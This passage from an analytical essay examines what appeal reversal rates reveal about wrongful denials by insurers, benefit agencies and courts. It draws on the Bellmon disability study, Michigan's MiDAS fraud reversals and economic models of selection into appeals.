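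Without those numbers, nobody can calculate the appeal rate. An insurer that reports approving 0 percent after appeal may have rejected a thousand appeals or received none. Nor can anyone correctly combine overturn rates across insurers. Suppose one insurer overturns 9 of 10 appealed denials and another, with the same number of members, overturns 396 of 990. The average of the two rates is 65 percent, but patients won only 40.5 percent of the appeals. KFF had to weight insurers by membership, so its market-wide overturn rates, such as 67 percent for Medicare Advantage, may differ considerably from the share of appeals that patients won.

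The required figures also lump together all medical services except prescription drugs, and insurers need not give reasons for their decisions. An insurer that refuses almost every nursing facility stay but approves almost every scan could report a low denial rate. Under current guidance, insurers are also supposed to combine internal and external appeals, so the figures don't show whether an insurer reversed its own decision or an outside reviewer overruled it.

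Denial rates also depend on which requests need approval. Some insurers run "gold card" programmes, which exempt doctors whose requests they nearly always approve. Suppose trusted doctors send 600 requests and the insurer denies 5 percent of them, while other doctors send 400 and it denies 20 percent. The insurer denies 110 of the 1,000 requests, or 11 percent. If it then exempts the trusted doctors, it denies 80 of 400 requests. Its denial rate rises to 20 percent, even though it denies fewer requests and judges the remaining ones as before.

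Conversely, an insurer can lower its denial rate by requiring approval for routine services that it always approves. In an earlier analysis of Medicare Advantage, KFF found that insurers with more requests per member denied a smaller share of them, so denials per member were about the same. The record should therefore include denials per member and the dates when the insurer changed its approval requirements.

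Regulators have started to close some of these gaps. Under a template issued in July 2026, insurers are "expected" to report counts but are not required to. A proposed rule would require the counts and set standard denominators, but it would not require separate figures for each type of service. Massachusetts has shown that separate figures are feasible by requiring insurers in its private market to submit counts for each category in 2025.

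### Breaking reversals down

If the record is detailed enough, an investigator can group reversals by reason, adjudicator, office, contractor and date. The Inspector General could identify the 97 percent overturn rate for naviHealth, a contractor, only by separating its denials from all others.

In *Rethinking Judicial Review of High Volume Agency Adjudication*, Gelbach and Marcus propose a table for doing this with disability appeals. Each row is an administrative law judge and each column is a specific flaw, such as failing to justify a finding about the claimant's credibility. Each cell gives the share of that judge's cases in which the court agreed, out of those where the claimant alleged the flaw. They knew of no court that used the method. They give three versions of the table, each with hypothetical figures for four flaws. Two of the flaws are enough to show the patterns, here in percentages.

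| Office | Judge | Bad judges: credibility | Bad judges: mental disorder | Bad office: credibility | Bad office: mental disorder | Bad rule: credibility | Bad rule: mental disorder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 40 | 29 | 60 | 60 | 25 | 65 |
| 1 | 2 | 25 | 33 | 63 | 33 | 33 | 66 |
| 1 | 3 | 62 | 74 | 40 | 59 | 44 | 59 |
| 2 | 4 | 33 | 40 | 33 | 33 | 37 | 64 |
| 2 | 5 | 64 | 72 | 27 | 40 | 19 | 70 |
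| 2 | 6 | 19 | 42 | 19 | 42 | 30 | 62 |

In the "bad judges" columns, judges 3 and 5 do much worse than their colleagues on both flaws, so they are probably the cause. In the "bad office" columns, most of the high figures are in office 1, which suggests poor management there. In the "bad rule" columns, all six judges do badly on mental disorders and much better on credibility. Six judges in two offices are unlikely to make the same mistake independently, so the likely cause is an instruction they all follow.

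The record has to identify the specific flaws in decisions. Before 2012, for example, the agency's decision template included a badly written paragraph that suggested the judge had assessed the claimant's credibility improperly. A column recording only remands would not have identified that paragraph. The appeal body must also be free to reject the agency's rules. An internal tribunal has to follow the same policy as the judges it reviews, so it will uphold decisions that apply a bad rule correctly.

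A table of remands also cannot show that a judge grants too many claims. In fiscal 2010 David Daugherty, a disability judge in West Virginia, granted 1,280 of the 1,284 claims he decided. He later admitted taking kickbacks from a lawyer whose clients he approved. His awards never reached a federal court because the agency generally cannot appeal them. A count of grants and denials by judge would have made him stand out.

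Federal courts remand only about six cases a year for each disability judge, so many cells in a real table of judges and flaws would contain only a handful of cases. Suppose the true rate for every judge and every flaw is 40 percent, and each cell covers 10 cases. About one cell in six will still show 60 percent or more by chance, or about four cells in a table with six judges and four flaws. Across the agency's roughly 1,400 judges, a test with a 5 percent false alarm rate would flag about 70 even if none had done anything unusual.

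High figures in every column are harder to attribute to luck, but they are weaker evidence against a judge than they seem because one bad decision can count in several columns. The best protection against mistaking luck for a pattern is to choose the comparisons in advance and check any suspicious result against the next year's cases. Investigators also need to know how cases reach each judge, office or contractor, because one that receives harder cases may have more reversals without being any worse at deciding them.

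### Two rules that reversals exposed

In the early 1980s the Social Security Administration stopped disability benefits for hundreds of thousands of people. Appeals to the federal courts surged, and the share the courts remanded rose from 19 percent in 1980 to nearly 60 percent in 1984. Ordinary mistakes by individual judges would not have tripled the rate in four years. Gelbach and Marcus write that the surge quickly exposed faults in the agency's policies on mental impairments and on reviewing existing recipients.

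The date of the increase suggested a change in policy, but the overall figure could not show which policy was responsible. The mix of cases had also changed, since many of the new appeals came from people losing benefits they already had. The overall remand rate could have risen even if the agency was handling new applications as before. Separate remand rates for new applications and terminations would have shown whether that handling had changed.

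The second case comes from Michigan, where the unemployment insurance agency began using a computer system called MiDAS in October 2013 to detect fraud and impose penalties. MiDAS accused people of fraud instead of refusing requests, but the accused could appeal in much the same way. Michigan Public (2016), a radio network, reported the state auditor's finding that only 8 percent of the fraud findings were upheld on appeal. Many people never received notice, and those who did had only 30 days to contest the accusation.

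The agency then reviewed its own decisions. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that the system had flagged 53,633 cases and that 93 percent of those in the first review were wrong. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) gave the count as 20,965 out of 22,427.

The final review covered 62,784 cases in which people had received a fraud penalty and had not appealed. According to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), the state reversed 85 percent of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone and 44 percent of the 22,589 in which staff had also been involved, or about 70 percent overall. Only 4,955 other cases from the period, about 7 percent of the combined total, had been resolved through appeals.

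In the year to September 2016, administrative law judges reversed or changed 41 percent of all the agency's decisions that came before them. The problem was much clearer in the figures for fraud findings alone than in this overall rate, and clearer still in the figures for fraud findings made without staff.

The reasons for reversal showed which rule was faulty. In *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency reported on its partly finished review of the cases that involved staff. In 72 percent of the reversals, the agency had spread a person's wages evenly over a three-month quarter. Under this method, someone who earned $1,000 a week for six weeks, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other seven, would be recorded as earning about $462 in every week of the quarter. They would appear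 to have worked while claiming, even if they had reported their earnings honestly. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice.

Another 15 percent of the reversals were due to new information from the claimant, and 7.5 percent were due to evidence that arrived after the original decision. The agency's defence would have been much stronger if these had been the main reasons.

The reversals do not prove that all these people were entitled to their money. The agency reversed wage-averaging cases unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown. Many employers did not, so some reversals reflect missing evidence. In its final report, the state said that most of the people it cleared had received benefits they were not entitled to, but had not intended fraud. The record for a system like this needs separate entries for the fraud finding and the overpayment, because the fraud finding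 can be overturned while the overpayment stands.

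## Deciding what a reversal means

In Michigan, investigators found a faulty rule through the recorded reasons for reversals. Most records are less helpful, so investigators have to work out why the outcome changed. The first decision-maker may have misjudged the file, new evidence may have arrived, or the person's condition may have changed. The appeal body may also have applied a different standard or made a mistake.

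| Cause | How to recognize it | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Error on the original file | The file already justified a grant under the operator's own rules | The error looks obvious to a reader who knows that the appeal succeeded |
| New evidence | The decisive document or testimony arrived after the denial | Many appeals contain new evidence that makes no difference |
| Change in condition | Medical records date the decline to after the denial | A late document may describe an earlier condition |
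| Different standard | The two bodies' rules give different answers on the same file | Two bodies can share a written rule and apply it differently |
| Error by the reviewer | A higher body, or a blind second review, supports the denial | The higher body may be wrong too |

A reversal is the clearest evidence of a bad first decision when that decision was wrong on the original file. But a reversal that results from applying a different standard on appeal can reveal more about the system's effective objective, because an operator that wants to save money may set a stricter standard than the law requires.

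### Evidence for each cause

The most detailed figures come from US disability hearings. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the Social Security Administration's research on why judges so often overturned denials by the state agencies that first decide and reconsider claims for the agency. *Social Security Disability* (1997) reported that about three-quarters of appealed cases contained new evidence, but that it was decisive in only about 27 percent of awards. Attributing a reversal to new evidence whenever the file contains some would therefore greatly overstate how often it is the cause.

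Testimony is harder to classify. Judges who reviewed a sample of the awards thought a favourable view of the claimant's credibility had contributed to 34 percent of them. UK disability benefit appeals raise the same difficulty, because the tribunal can question the claimant. Suppose a claimant says she needs help to dress, and the tribunal believes her. If nobody had asked her before, her answer is new evidence, although the failure to ask may itself be a fault in the first decision. If she had written the same thing on her claim form, the tribunal has believed a statement the department already had and discounted. A note that "oral evidence" decided the appeal does not show which of these happened.

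A UK tribunal considers the claimant's condition at the time of the original decision, so a later decline should not win the appeal. US judges can take a later decline into account, and claimants waited almost a year on average for a hearing, but GAO found that worsening health probably did not explain many awards. In about 93 percent of awards, the judge dated the start of the disability to before the state agency's denial. This evidence is good but not conclusive, because an earlier date usually means more back pay, so claimants and their lawyers have a reason to argue for one.

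English school admissions show how much the standard an appeal panel applies can affect the reversal rate. Parents who are refused a place can appeal to an independent panel, which can admit the child if the family's reasons outweigh the school's case against taking another pupil. The test is stricter for children aged about four to seven when one more child would break the legal limit of 30 pupils per teacher. Cerrone, Hermstrüwer and Ortega (2026) report in *School Choice with Appeals* that 9.7 percent of appeals for these infant classes succeeded in 2024/25, compared with 28.3 percent for other primary classes. The families may differ too, but one would expect a gap that large from the stricter test. A parent who wins by outweighing the school's case has not shown that the school applied its admissions rules wrongly.

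Reviewers also make mistakes, and how much this matters depends on the cases they receive. Halberstam, in *Trial and Error*, a 2015 study of US state supreme courts, sets out the arithmetic. If *w* is the share of appealed decisions that are wrong and *s* is the chance that the reviewer rules correctly, then

reversal rate = *w* × *s* + (1 − *w*) × (1 − *s*)

The reversal rate is the share of appeals in which the reviewer corrects an error plus the share in which it overturns a sound decision. A reviewer that is right 90 percent of the time reverses 26 percent of appealed decisions if 20 percent of them are wrong, and almost a third of those reversals are mistakes. If 70 percent are wrong, it reverses 66 percent, and about one reversal in twenty is a mistake. Reviewer error is therefore a better explanation for a low reversal rate than for a very high one.

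Halberstam found that five-judge courts reversed 28 percent of the decisions they reviewed, and that larger courts reversed more. Assuming that larger courts do not receive more wrong decisions, he concluded that their extra reversals were probably mistakes. His conclusion also assumes that each case has a correct answer, which is doubtful when a supreme court takes a case to settle what the law is.

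A more direct test is whether the reversals are themselves upheld on review. In fiscal year 1985 Social Security's Appeals Council checked 5,860 of the judges' awards and reversed 231. Claimants took 136 of those reversals to court. GAO's *Social Security's Bellmon Reviews* (1989) reports that the courts upheld the Council in only 12, reversed it in 59 and remanded 64, with one still pending. The claimants who sued may have had the strongest cases, but the courts upheld the Council so rarely that its reversals are a poor guide to which awards were wrong.

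### The Bellmon study

The best attempt to separate the causes is still the Social Security Administration's *The Bellmon Report*, published in 1982. Congress had ordered the agency in 1980 to review its judges' decisions, under an amendment named after Senator Henry Bellmon. Legislators were worried that more claimants were appealing and that judges were overturning so many denials.

The researchers drew a random sample of 3,600 decisions judges made between September 1980 and January 1981. They sampled separately by type of benefit, by outcome and by how often the judge granted claims, then weighted the results to represent all such decisions. Two groups decided the cases again. Examiners and doctors from the agency's quality assessment office applied the manual that state agencies must follow, and the Appeals Council applied the judges' rules. Neither group met the claimant or knew what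 the judge had decided, and their answers did not affect anyone's benefits.

The Council did not have enough staff to review every case, so it decided 2,183, including nearly all of those in which the examiners had disagreed with the judge and about a sixth of those in which they had agreed. The agreed cases were included partly to keep the Council from guessing the earlier decisions.

The judges had allowed 64 percent of the claims. The Appeals Council would have allowed 48 percent, and the examiners only 13 percent.

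The Council disagreed with the judges more often than their overall grant rates suggest. It would have refused 37 percent of the claims that judges had granted and would have granted 21 percent of those they had refused. In total, it disagreed with them in about 31 percent of cases, almost twice the 16-point gap between their overall grant rates. Even when the two agreed on the outcome, they often disagreed on the reason. When a judge granted a claim because the condition matched one on the agency's list of disabling impairments, the Council granted it on the same basis only 41 percent of the time.

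To test the effect of meeting the claimant, the researchers edited the hearing transcripts from about 1,000 of the cases. They removed the claimant's testimony and any remarks about the claimant's appearance, but kept the testimony of expert witnesses. A new group of 48 judges, chosen to be as generous on average as the originals, then decided the cases on paper. The new judges allowed 46 percent of the claims, compared with 63 percent for the original judges.

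Part of this drop may have come from the experiment itself. The new judges knew nobody's benefits were at stake, which could have made them stricter or more lenient. But their 46 percent is close to the Council's 48 percent, which suggests the Council may have seemed strict mainly because it had not met the claimants. The comparison is rough because the Council's files could include recordings of the hearings.

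Another 48 judges then received the same cases without any evidence added after the state agency's last denial, and they allowed 31 percent. Almost all of the new medical evidence concerned conditions the claimant had already reported. In the one-fifth of cases with no new evidence, the two groups of judges saw identical files and allowed 40 and 36 percent, a difference small enough to be chance.

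The examiners also decided these cases on the original evidence and allowed 12 percent. Combining the results gives a rough breakdown of the judges' 63 percent.

| Source of the grants | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Claims that met the state agencies' own standards on the original file | 12 |
| Further claims that judges would allow on the same file | 19 |
| Evidence added after the last denial | 15 |
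| The claimant's appearance, plus any effect of the experiment | 17 |
| Total | 63 |

On these figures, about a fifth of the judges' grants corrected errors that the state agencies could have found by applying their own rules to their own files. The breakdown compares overall rates rather than tracing individual cases, and it might have been different if the evidence had been removed in a different order. The sample contained only people who had appealed to a judge, so it does not give an error rate for all denials.

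The 19 points in the second row are the hardest to interpret. Judges often granted claims by finding that a person could not do even the full range of desk work. In the later research that GAO reviewed, judges put 66 percent of the people they awarded benefits for physical conditions in that category, while reviewers using the state agencies' approach put fewer than 6 percent of the same people there. Yet when Social Security compared the manual with the regulations, it found no substantive difference. The judges and the state agencies seem to have disagreed mainly about how to apply the rules, with the agencies relying more on laboratory findings and the judges more on pain, fatigue and the opinions of claimants' own doctors.

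Management may have widened the gap between the state agencies and the judges. The Social Security Administration acknowledged tightening its control of the state agencies after the programme's costs quadrupled in the early and mid-1970s. The share of first claims that the state agencies allowed fell from around 40 percent to 33 percent in 1980. Over the last three years of that period, the judges' allowance rate rose from 47 to 58 percent. The Administration pointed out that the judges' rate would rise in this way if they went on granting the same kinds of claims. A wish to save money would explain the tightening, but so would a belief that the state agencies had been too generous.

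### The baseline problem

An appeal body can also apply a different standard without meaning to, because of the cases it sees. In *Rethinking Judicial Review of High Volume Agency Adjudication*, Gelbach and Marcus call this the baseline problem. Disability judges see strong, weak and borderline claims, while federal judges see only the denials that claimants chose to challenge.

Suppose claims could be scored from 0 to 100 for strength, and a disability judge grants every claim above 60. Most appeals involve claims that scored between 40 and 60. A claim that scored 58 fell just short for the disability judge, but it is one of the strongest the federal judge will see. If the federal judge learns what counts as a strong claim from those cases, he or she may set the threshold at 55 and find an error in a denial that the disability judge would consider ordinary.

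A disability judge may have read dozens of letters in which one doctor describes different patients in the same words. "We know which doctors are trustworthy and which ones aren't," one judge told researchers, "but we can't put this in a decision." A federal judge who sees only one of these letters has no reason to doubt it, and may fault the disability judge for giving it little weight.

Gelbach and Marcus think federal judges' extra time and staff probably outweigh the judges' narrower view. If the agency's chief judge was right that most of the decisions the courts sent back had broken the agency's own policy, the courts were mostly finding errors rather than just applying a different standard.

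A better test would be to give reviewers a mixture of grants and denials without telling them which is which. The Bellmon study came close to this, although the Council saw few of the clear cases on which judge and examiner had agreed. If reviewers reverse fewer denials when they also see grants, the baseline problem explains part of the reversal rate.

### What happens after a remand

When a court remands a case, the new decision may not settle whether the original denial was wrong. GAO's *Disability Programs* (2007) estimates that 66 percent of remanded claimants eventually get benefits. An extract from the same study in *GAO Report on Court Remands* (2007) shows that between 1995 and 2005 the courts upheld 44 percent of denials on average and reversed only 6 percent outright.

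In the Bellmon study, the Appeals Council would have granted 21 percent of a representative sample of claims that judges had denied. The gap between 21 and 66 percent suggests that cases remanded by the courts are much stronger than the average denied claim, although the two figures are decades apart and come from different reviewers.

The 66 percent still does not measure the share of remanded denials that were wrong when the judge made them. The new hearing may come years after the denial, when the claimant has more medical evidence or is in worse health. The claimant may also have turned 50, when the agency's rules become more generous. Someone with a high school education and no skilled work experience who can do only desk work may be refused at 49 but qualify at 50. An investigator should therefore check the date from which the new decision awards benefits. If it is later than the original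 denial, that denial may have been correct.

The other 34 percent don't show that the courts were wrong to intervene either. A judge who gave poor reasons for discounting a doctor's opinion can supply better ones and refuse the claim again. The original reasoning was then faulty, even though the outcome may have been right.

Remands of awards show the same thing in the other direction. In 1985 the Appeals Council sent 298 awards back to judges, and 231 of the claimants won again at that stage. Another 47 got benefits after further appeals or new applications, bringing the total to 93 percent. Counting each of those remands as a wrongful grant would have been wrong in most cases, at least by the judges' standards.

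### When the reviewer changes

A reversal rate can also change because the appeal body has changed, even if the quality of first decisions has not. In 2002 the US Attorney General changed the procedures of the Board of Immigration Appeals to speed up its reviews, a reform known as streamlining. *Rethinking Judicial Review of High Volume Agency Adjudication* reports that the Board then sent far fewer cases back to immigration judges, while those judges' decisions were drawing scathing criticism. At the worst point, Board members had seven to ten minutes for an average case. Anyone relying on the Board's remand rate would have concluded that the immigration judges were improving.

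The surge in federal court appeals that followed pointed to the opposite conclusion, but it also changed how those courts worked. The Ninth Circuit sent 60 percent of its immigration cases to staff attorneys, who prepared them quickly and presented them aloud to panels of judges. The judges had usually read nothing in advance and decided 100 to 150 cases in two or three days. Between 2002 and 2006, the share of immigrants who won there appears to have fallen sharply. Their cases may have been weaker on average, since so many more people were appealing, but the judges also had much less time to find errors.

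The Board's rules are changing again, and the new 10-day deadline will affect who reaches the Board. Turnover among immigration judges and the rise in asylum denials are also changing the decisions it reviews. If the Board reverses fewer decisions in 2027, the cause could be the deadline, the Board or the immigration judges. To isolate the Board's effect, experienced readers could decide a random sample of its cases from before and after the deadline change, without knowing the dates or outcomes.

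Pressure can change how a reviewer decides even when the written rules stay the same. After the Bellmon study, Social Security began checking the awards of judges who granted 70 percent or more of their claims. The official in charge of hearings had a performance goal of reducing the judges' allowance rates. The share of claims that judges allowed fell from 61.8 percent in 1981 to 54.5 percent in 1983. It began to rise in 1984, when the agency stopped targeting those judges, and was back to 61.5 percent by 1986. GAO could not say whether the reviews had caused the fall, because the economy, the law and the state agencies' denial rates were also changing.

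### Coding a sample of reversals

An investigator with access to the files can estimate how common each cause of reversal is by having trained readers re-decide a sample of cases in stages.

1. Draw a random sample of reversals and mix in some denials that the appeal body upheld. The coders should not know which are which.
2. Remove the outcome and the appeal body's reasons. Gartner (2025), in *Health Insurance Coverage Rule Interpretation Corpus*, used published summaries of health insurance appeals in New York and California and found that the reasons typically gave away the outcome, while the background usually did not. The summaries varied so much that searching for keywords could not separate the two, so he began by marking the background passages by hand.
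3. Sort the evidence into three bundles, as the Bellmon researchers did. The first holds everything the first decision-maker had. The second holds evidence that already existed but arrived later, and the third holds evidence created after the denial.
4. Ask two coders to decide the case separately, using only the first bundle and the operator's own rules. If they would grant it, code the reversal as an error on the original file.
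5. If they would refuse it, have them apply the appeal body's rules to the same bundle. If they would now grant it, code a different standard.
6. If they would still refuse it, add the second bundle, along with any later document or testimony about the person's condition at the time of the denial. If that changes the answer, code new evidence.
7. Add whatever remains. If the coders would grant the request only because the person's condition got worse, code a change in condition.
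8. If they would still refuse it, show the appeal body's reasons to a third reader. Code a reviewer error only if that reader can identify the mistake, and otherwise leave the cause as unknown.

The order of the steps affects the results. Some appeals succeed only because new evidence meets a more generous standard, and this procedure would code them as new evidence. Coders should mark such cases so the investigator can see how much the totals depend on the order. The investigator should also report how often the two coders disagreed, since frequent disagreement suggests that the cases were close or the rules were vague.

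The upheld denials serve as a check on the coders. If the coders find an error on the original file in 40 percent of reversals but also in 30 percent of upheld denials, they may be more lenient than the appeal body, or the appeal body may be missing errors. Either way, the 40 percent figure does little to explain why those appeals succeeded.

One attempt to classify reversals shows how large the unknown category can be. *A Study of Appellate Reversals* (Newman, 1992) sorts 491 decisions in which the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont changed or sent back a lower court's judgment. Of these, 94 depended on the meaning of a federal statute, 59 sent the case back for more findings, and only 7 rejected a finding of fact as clearly wrong. Another 103, about a fifth, were classed as "miscellaneous". Jon Newman, a judge on that court, concluded that most of the reversals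 concerned reasonably debatable points of law, though he had taken part in nearly a quarter of them and admitted that he was not an unbiased witness. Appeals courts also generally accept the trial court's findings of fact, so factual errors were unlikely to appear in his count however common they were.

A few hundred files are enough to distinguish a common cause from a rare one. If coders attribute 30 percent of a random sample of 200 reversals to errors on the original file, the margin of error from sampling is about 6 percentage points. Comparing contractors or offices takes a larger sample, because each needs enough cases of its own.

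## Working out who appeals

A sample of reversals contains only denials that somebody challenged, however carefully coders classify it. To learn anything about the unchallenged denials, an investigator has to work out why some people appeal and others do not.

### The decision to appeal

Suppose an insurer refuses a claim worth *v*. Let *b* be the claimant's own estimate of the chance of winning an appeal, and *h* what the appeal would cost in money, time and strain. Appealing is worthwhile when

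*b* × *v* > *h*

A claimant's knowledge affects the decision to appeal through *b*, their estimate of the chance of winning. If the claim is worth $1,000 and an appeal costs $200, the claimant should appeal whenever the chance of winning is above 20 percent. A claimant whose true chance is 90 percent, but who takes the refusal letter as final and guesses 10 percent, will drop a claim that would probably have succeeded. The insurer knows the true chance from thousands of earlier appeals.

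A lawyer can correct a person's guess about their chance of winning, improve the chance itself and take over much of the work, but the fee adds to *h*. Lawyers paid only when they win also turn away weak cases, so people with lawyers may have had stronger claims to begin with. Illness can make an appeal more or less likely, because a sick person may need the benefit more but be less able to fight for it. Detention adds to *h* each month the appeal lasts. Delay lowers *v*, sometimes to almost nothing, as when a patient needs a nursing facility this week and the ruling comes next month.

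These costs vary widely from person to person. In *The Litigious Plaintiff Hypothesis*, Eisenberg and Farber model lawsuits by assuming that the cost of litigating varies more among individuals than among companies. Most of those who appeal against an agency or insurer are individuals.

The cost of appealing can change the reversal rate even when first decisions stay the same. Suppose a system refuses people whose chances of winning an appeal are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, everyone knows their own chance, and each claim is worth $1,000. If an appeal costs $200, everyone with a chance above 20 percent appeals, so the appeal rate is 80 percent and the reversal rate is 60 percent. If an appeal costs $800, the appeal rate falls to 20 percent and the reversal rate rises to 90 percent. In both cases, half of the denials would have been reversed if everyone had appealed.

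Few patients appeal Medicare's nursing facility denials, and most appeals succeed. This pattern resembles the $800 example, but it would also fit a system whose denials were nearly all wrong and whose patients appealed at random.

### Why close cases reach judgment

Economists first worked out the effects of selection in private lawsuits, which the two sides can settle before trial. In 1984 George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued that the disputes that reach judgment are not a random sample, and that under certain conditions plaintiffs will win about half of them whatever the law is. *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (Klerman and Lee, 2025) sets out the argument in full.

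Each dispute has a position on a line that measures how far the defendant's conduct departed from the legal standard. The standard is a point on that line, with winning cases for the plaintiff on one side and losing cases on the other. Both parties know where the standard is, but each estimates the position of their own case with some error. From that estimate, each works out a probability that the plaintiff will win. Call the plaintiff's figure *P_p* and the defendant's *P_d*. If *J* is the damages, *C* the combined cost of a trial and *S* the combined cost of settling, they go to trial when

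*P_p* − *P_d* > (*C* − *S*)/*J*

A case goes to trial only if the plaintiff is more optimistic than the defendant by enough to outweigh the saving from a settlement. If damages are $100,000 and a trial costs $20,000 more than a settlement, the plaintiff's estimate of their chance of winning must exceed the defendant's estimate of that chance by more than 20 percentage points.

Suppose the plaintiff's estimate puts the case exactly on the standard, and the defendant's estimate is one standard error less favourable to the plaintiff. They put the plaintiff's chance of winning at 50 and 16 percent, so they go to trial. If both estimates shift two standard errors in the defendant's favour, the parties disagree about the facts as much as before, but the probabilities fall to about 2 and 0.1 percent, and they settle. Trials therefore cluster near the standard. As the parties' estimates become more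 accurate, the cases they try lie closer to it, about half on each side, and the plaintiffs' win rate approaches 50 percent.

Priest and Klein concluded that win rates reveal nothing about the legal standard or the quality of the cases. If that were true of appeals, reversal rates would be useless for identifying an effective objective. But in their model, the win rate reaches exactly 50 percent only in the limit where the parties make no errors, and in that limit nobody goes to trial. Priest and Klein thought real courts were close to this limit because only about 1 percent of US cases were tried, and they inferred that the other 99 percent settled. Later research found that judges decide many of those other cases on motions before trial. Klerman and Lee put the US settlement rate at about two-thirds, and report rates of 20 percent or less in many other countries.

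The model also fits appeals against agencies poorly. A refused claimant decides alone whether to appeal, and a benefits agency rarely bargains over whether someone is disabled. The model predicts a 50 percent reversal rate because the opposing parties settle the clear cases. SSI hearings normally have no opposing party who could settle, so the 48 percent reversal rate at hearings for people who applied in 2021 does not confirm the model, even though it is close to 50 percent.

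Insurers can settle by conceding, but they often have more at stake than the claim, such as a star rating. Priest and Klein predicted that a defendant with more to lose will win more than half of the cases that reach judgment. Evidence for this in ordinary litigation is weak. Klerman and Lee cite one study in which plaintiffs' win rates were 3.8 percent lower when the defendant had more at stake, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

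There is better evidence that the two sides settle some kinds of cases more often than others. In a study of medical malpractice by Studdert and Mello, experts read the files of both settled and tried claims. Only 10 percent of the claims that involved a medical error went to trial, compared with 23 percent of the claims without one. Trials alone would therefore have led people to underestimate how often patients had a good case. An independent reviewer's reversal rate could mislead in the same way if an insurer concedes its worst denials before they reach the reviewer.

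Selection also depends on whether the government is a party. Eisenberg and Farber's *The Government as Litigant* examined about 350,000 federal injury and job discrimination cases. They found broad support for a model that predicts different trial rates and win rates for the government and private litigants.

### When appeals pick out wrong decisions

Shavell's *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (1995) gives the most hopeful account of selection. Losing parties often know whether the decision was wrong, and an appeals process uses that knowledge and saves money because the higher tribunal sits only when someone appeals. Suppose wrongly refused claimants win 90 percent of their appeals and correctly refused claimants win 20 percent. With $1,000 at stake, any cost of appeal between $200 and $900 will attract the wrongly refused and deter the correctly refused, so every denial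 that nobody appeals will be correct.

For this to work, wrongly refused claimants have to know they have a good case and be able to afford the appeal. The reversal rate cannot show whether both are true. In the example, the rate is 90 percent whether all wrongly refused claimants appeal or only one in ten does.

Shavell also assumed that appeal judges draw no conclusion from someone's decision to appeal. Edward Schwartz objected that if only wronged people appeal, a judge who knows this has a reason to reverse every time, which gives people with bad cases a reason to appeal too. Shavell (1996), in *Reply to a Comment on The Appeals Process*, did not think this damaged his argument.

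Cameron and Kornhauser's *Decision Rules in a Judicial Hierarchy* (2005) shows when only wronged litigants will appeal, even if judges infer from an appeal that the litigant was wronged. In the model, an appeal court sometimes discovers the right answer for itself. When it does not, it reverses, because it assumes that only wronged litigants appeal. A litigant who deserved to lose can therefore win only if the court fails to discover the right answer. If $1,000 is at stake and an appeal costs $200, appealing is not worthwhile for that litigant as long as the court discovers the right answer more than 80 percent of the time. If the court is less reliable, some litigants with bad cases will also appeal.

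They also consider disputes in which only one side is sure to know the truth. When the first court cannot tell who is right, it should rule against the informed side, because that side will appeal if the ruling is wrong. A disability claimant often knows more about the illness than the agency does. By the same logic, an agency that wanted only to minimise errors might refuse every doubtful claim and let appeals correct the mistakes. Its reversal rate would be high, but its final decisions would be accurate. This is the best defence an operator could offer for a high reversal rate, but it fails if many wrongly refused people never appeal.

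### What win rates can still reveal

A win rate alone reveals very little about cases that never reached judgment. Shavell (1996), in *Any Frequency of Plaintiff Victory at Trial Is Possible*, proves that when one side knows more than the other, plaintiffs' win rate at trial can take any value, and so can the rate at which they would have won settled cases had those gone to trial.

Suppose an insurer refuses 20-day nursing stays that are worth $10,000 to each patient, and an outside appeal costs the patient $500. Half the patients know they have a 90 percent chance of winning, and the others know they have a 20 percent chance. The insurer cannot tell them apart, so it offers everyone four days, worth $2,000. The patients with weak cases accept, since an appeal would bring them only $1,500 on average. The others refuse and appeal, so 90 percent of the appeals that reach the outside reviewer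 succeed. If the stronger group's chance were 40 percent, they would still refuse the offer, and the success rate would be 40 percent. If the insurer knew the chances and the patients did not, it would concede the strong cases, and only the weak ones would reach the reviewer.

Comparing win rates can be more informative than looking at a single one. Klerman and Lee (2014), in *Inferences from Litigated Cases*, argue that selection removes only part of the difference in win rates between strong and weak groups of cases, so a change over time or a difference between decision-makers can still be evidence about the underlying cases or the legal standard. They find this both in Priest and Klein's model, under plausible assumptions, and in models where one side knows more than the other.

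Suppose a system issues 1,000 denials a year, and a perfectly accurate tribunal reviews the appeals. Last year 200 denials were wrongful. Half of those claimants appealed, and so did one in eight of the 800 whose denials were sound. The tribunal heard 200 appeals and reversed 100, or 50 percent. This year 400 denials are wrongful. If people appeal at the same rates, the tribunal hears 275 appeals and reverses 200, or 73 percent. In this case, the reversal rate rises because first decisions have got worse.

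But suppose the agency also shortened the deadline, so that only a fifth of the wrongly refused claimants now appeal. The tribunal hears 155 appeals and reverses 80, or 52 percent. Wrongful refusals have doubled, but the reversal rate has barely changed. An investigator who compares two years, or two offices, has to show that wrongly refused claimants appealed at about the same rate in both, and that correctly refused claimants did too.

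Klerman and Lee know of only one direct test of whether win rates respond to the quality of cases. In that test, Siegelman and Donohue expected weaker job discrimination claims in recessions, when people who lose a job have more reason to sue. The plaintiffs' win rate did fall in recessions, which supports the view that selection is only partial. Gelbach (2016) still calls Klerman and Lee "unduly optimistic" about using win rates to measure changes in legal rules. His caution applies to appeals because a change in an operator's rules may also change who appeals.

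### Harsh judges in the immigration courts

Hausman's 2016 study of US immigration courts, *The failure of immigration appeals*, is the clearest example of selection hiding differences between decision-makers. He asked whether appeals correct the differences between harsh and generous judges. Through a freedom of information request, he got an internal government database that recorded each immigrant's nationality, lawyer, charges and applications for relief from removal. He could use it to follow cases through the Board of Immigration Appeals and the federal courts. Stanford University's *Immigration appeals process lacks consistency, fairness, Stanford research shows* reports that he tracked more than 2 million cases between the early 1990s and 2014, and studied only immigrants who were never in custody during their cases.

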